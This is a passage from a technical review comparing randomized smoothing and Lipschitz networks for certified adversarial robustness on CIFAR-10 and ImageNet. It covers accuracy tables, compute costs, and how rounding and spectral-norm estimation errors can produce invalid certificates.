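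Only the lead at 0.42 is clearly large enough to matter. According to Hu and colleagues, most smoothing experiments use at most 1,000 test images, and a figure between 70% and 82% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The leads of 0.5 and 2.1 points could therefore be due to chance. However, Chen and colleagues used no extra data, and without generated images the best LipNeXt certifies only 73.2% at 0.14.

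Smoothing improved quickly to reach these figures. Sun and colleagues measured 57.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for Carlini and colleagues' off-the-shelf classifier with σ = 0.25. The best method before that of Chen and colleagues reached 64.6%.

Lipschitz networks depend heavily on generated training images. Lai and colleagues added 4 million generated images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by 12 points. Without such images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute a similar decline in even larger networks to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified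 accuracy.

Attacks can also fail on images that aren't certified. For a smaller BRONet with 37 million parameters, Lai and colleagues certified 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.42, but AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, left 62.6% correctly classified. At 0.14, the figures were 69.9% and 76.1%. The true share of robust images at each radius lies between the two figures.

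### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

On ImageNet, smoothing leads by much more. The smoothed classifier in this table is the denoised one from Carlini and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues tested.

| Model | Parameters | Radius 0 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 0.14 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
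| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |
| Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 857 million | 74.4 | – | – | 64.4 | 52.4 |

The two methods have directly comparable figures at radius 1, where smoothing certifies 52.4% of images and LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. Smoothing certifies more images at radius 1 than any of these Lipschitz networks does at radius 0.14. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so no single LipNeXt has both of the certified accuracies in the table. The smoothed classifier also benefits from extra data, because its transformer was trained on a larger collection of photographs before ImageNet.

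The two approaches differ just as much in how much computation they need. If we multiply parameters by runs, 10,000 noisy copies require about 4,000 times as much computation as one run of the largest LipNeXt. This measure is crude because the number of operations per parameter varies between designs.

Hu and colleagues present LipNeXt as evidence that Lipschitz networks benefit from being larger. At radius 1, it certifies 8 percentage points more than LiResNet. At radius 0.14, it leads BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point, despite having 23 times as many parameters. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 21.1% to 22.4%, and at that rate size alone won't close a gap of 30 points.

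The gap doesn't come from a limit on what Lipschitz functions can express. In a smoothed classifier, σ times the probit score of each class is a 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Murari and colleagues that a type of 1-Lipschitz network can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. One network per class could therefore approximate a smoothed classifier's radius R as closely as we like, without noise or sampling. The proof doesn't establish how large those networks would have to be or how to train them. Consistent with this, Delattre and colleagues attribute smoothing's better results to its freedom to use ordinary architectures.

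### When rounding breaks the proof

The proofs behind both certificates assume exact real numbers and correct code. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a certifier for Lipschitz networks in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about programs. In doing so, they found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, a widely used training and certification method. In one demonstration, the GloRo code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks produced many adversarial examples within that distance.

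Such errors often come from power iteration, which can underestimate a layer's spectral norm. The errors multiply across layers, so if the estimate for each of 32 layers is 1% too low, the product is too low by a factor of up to 1.38, and the certified radii are too large by the same factor. BRONet's orthogonal layers avoid this problem, but its first layer is an ordinary convolution whose norm still has to be estimated. On ImageNet, the same is true of its first seven layers.

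Some orthogonal layers are only approximately orthogonal. SOC, an older type, cuts off an infinite series, which can leave a Lipschitz constant above 1. Another type, LOT, uses Newton's method to compute a matrix square root. Lai and colleagues found that with a common random initialisation, LOT's matrices were still far from orthogonal after 50 iterations, five times the recommended number.

LipNeXt also cuts off a series, but the error is small. With the shortest version, I + A + A²/2, a training step stretches some vectors by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4), where θ is the rotation angle. This factor is always at least 1, so the error makes the certified radii too large. Hu and colleagues use this version only for steps in which the stretch is at most about two parts in ten million, and a correction at the end of each epoch removes the accumulated error.

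Rounding could matter more in the bfloat16 format. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/16 apart, while a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of only 0.2 to certify a radius of 0.14. If a network computed scores between 8 and 16 in bfloat16, rounding alone could decide whether an image counts as certified. Brau and colleagues warn more generally that, with reduced precision, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

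Smoothing has a different weakness, which is rounding error. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and the original value affects which sums can occur. A base classifier could in principle use the last digits of a noisy copy to tell which of two nearby images it came from. The proof assumes that the noisy copies of nearby images overlap too much for this. Voráček and Hein's false certificate, mentioned earlier, shows that rounding can invalidate the guarantee even when the sampling and the formula are correct.
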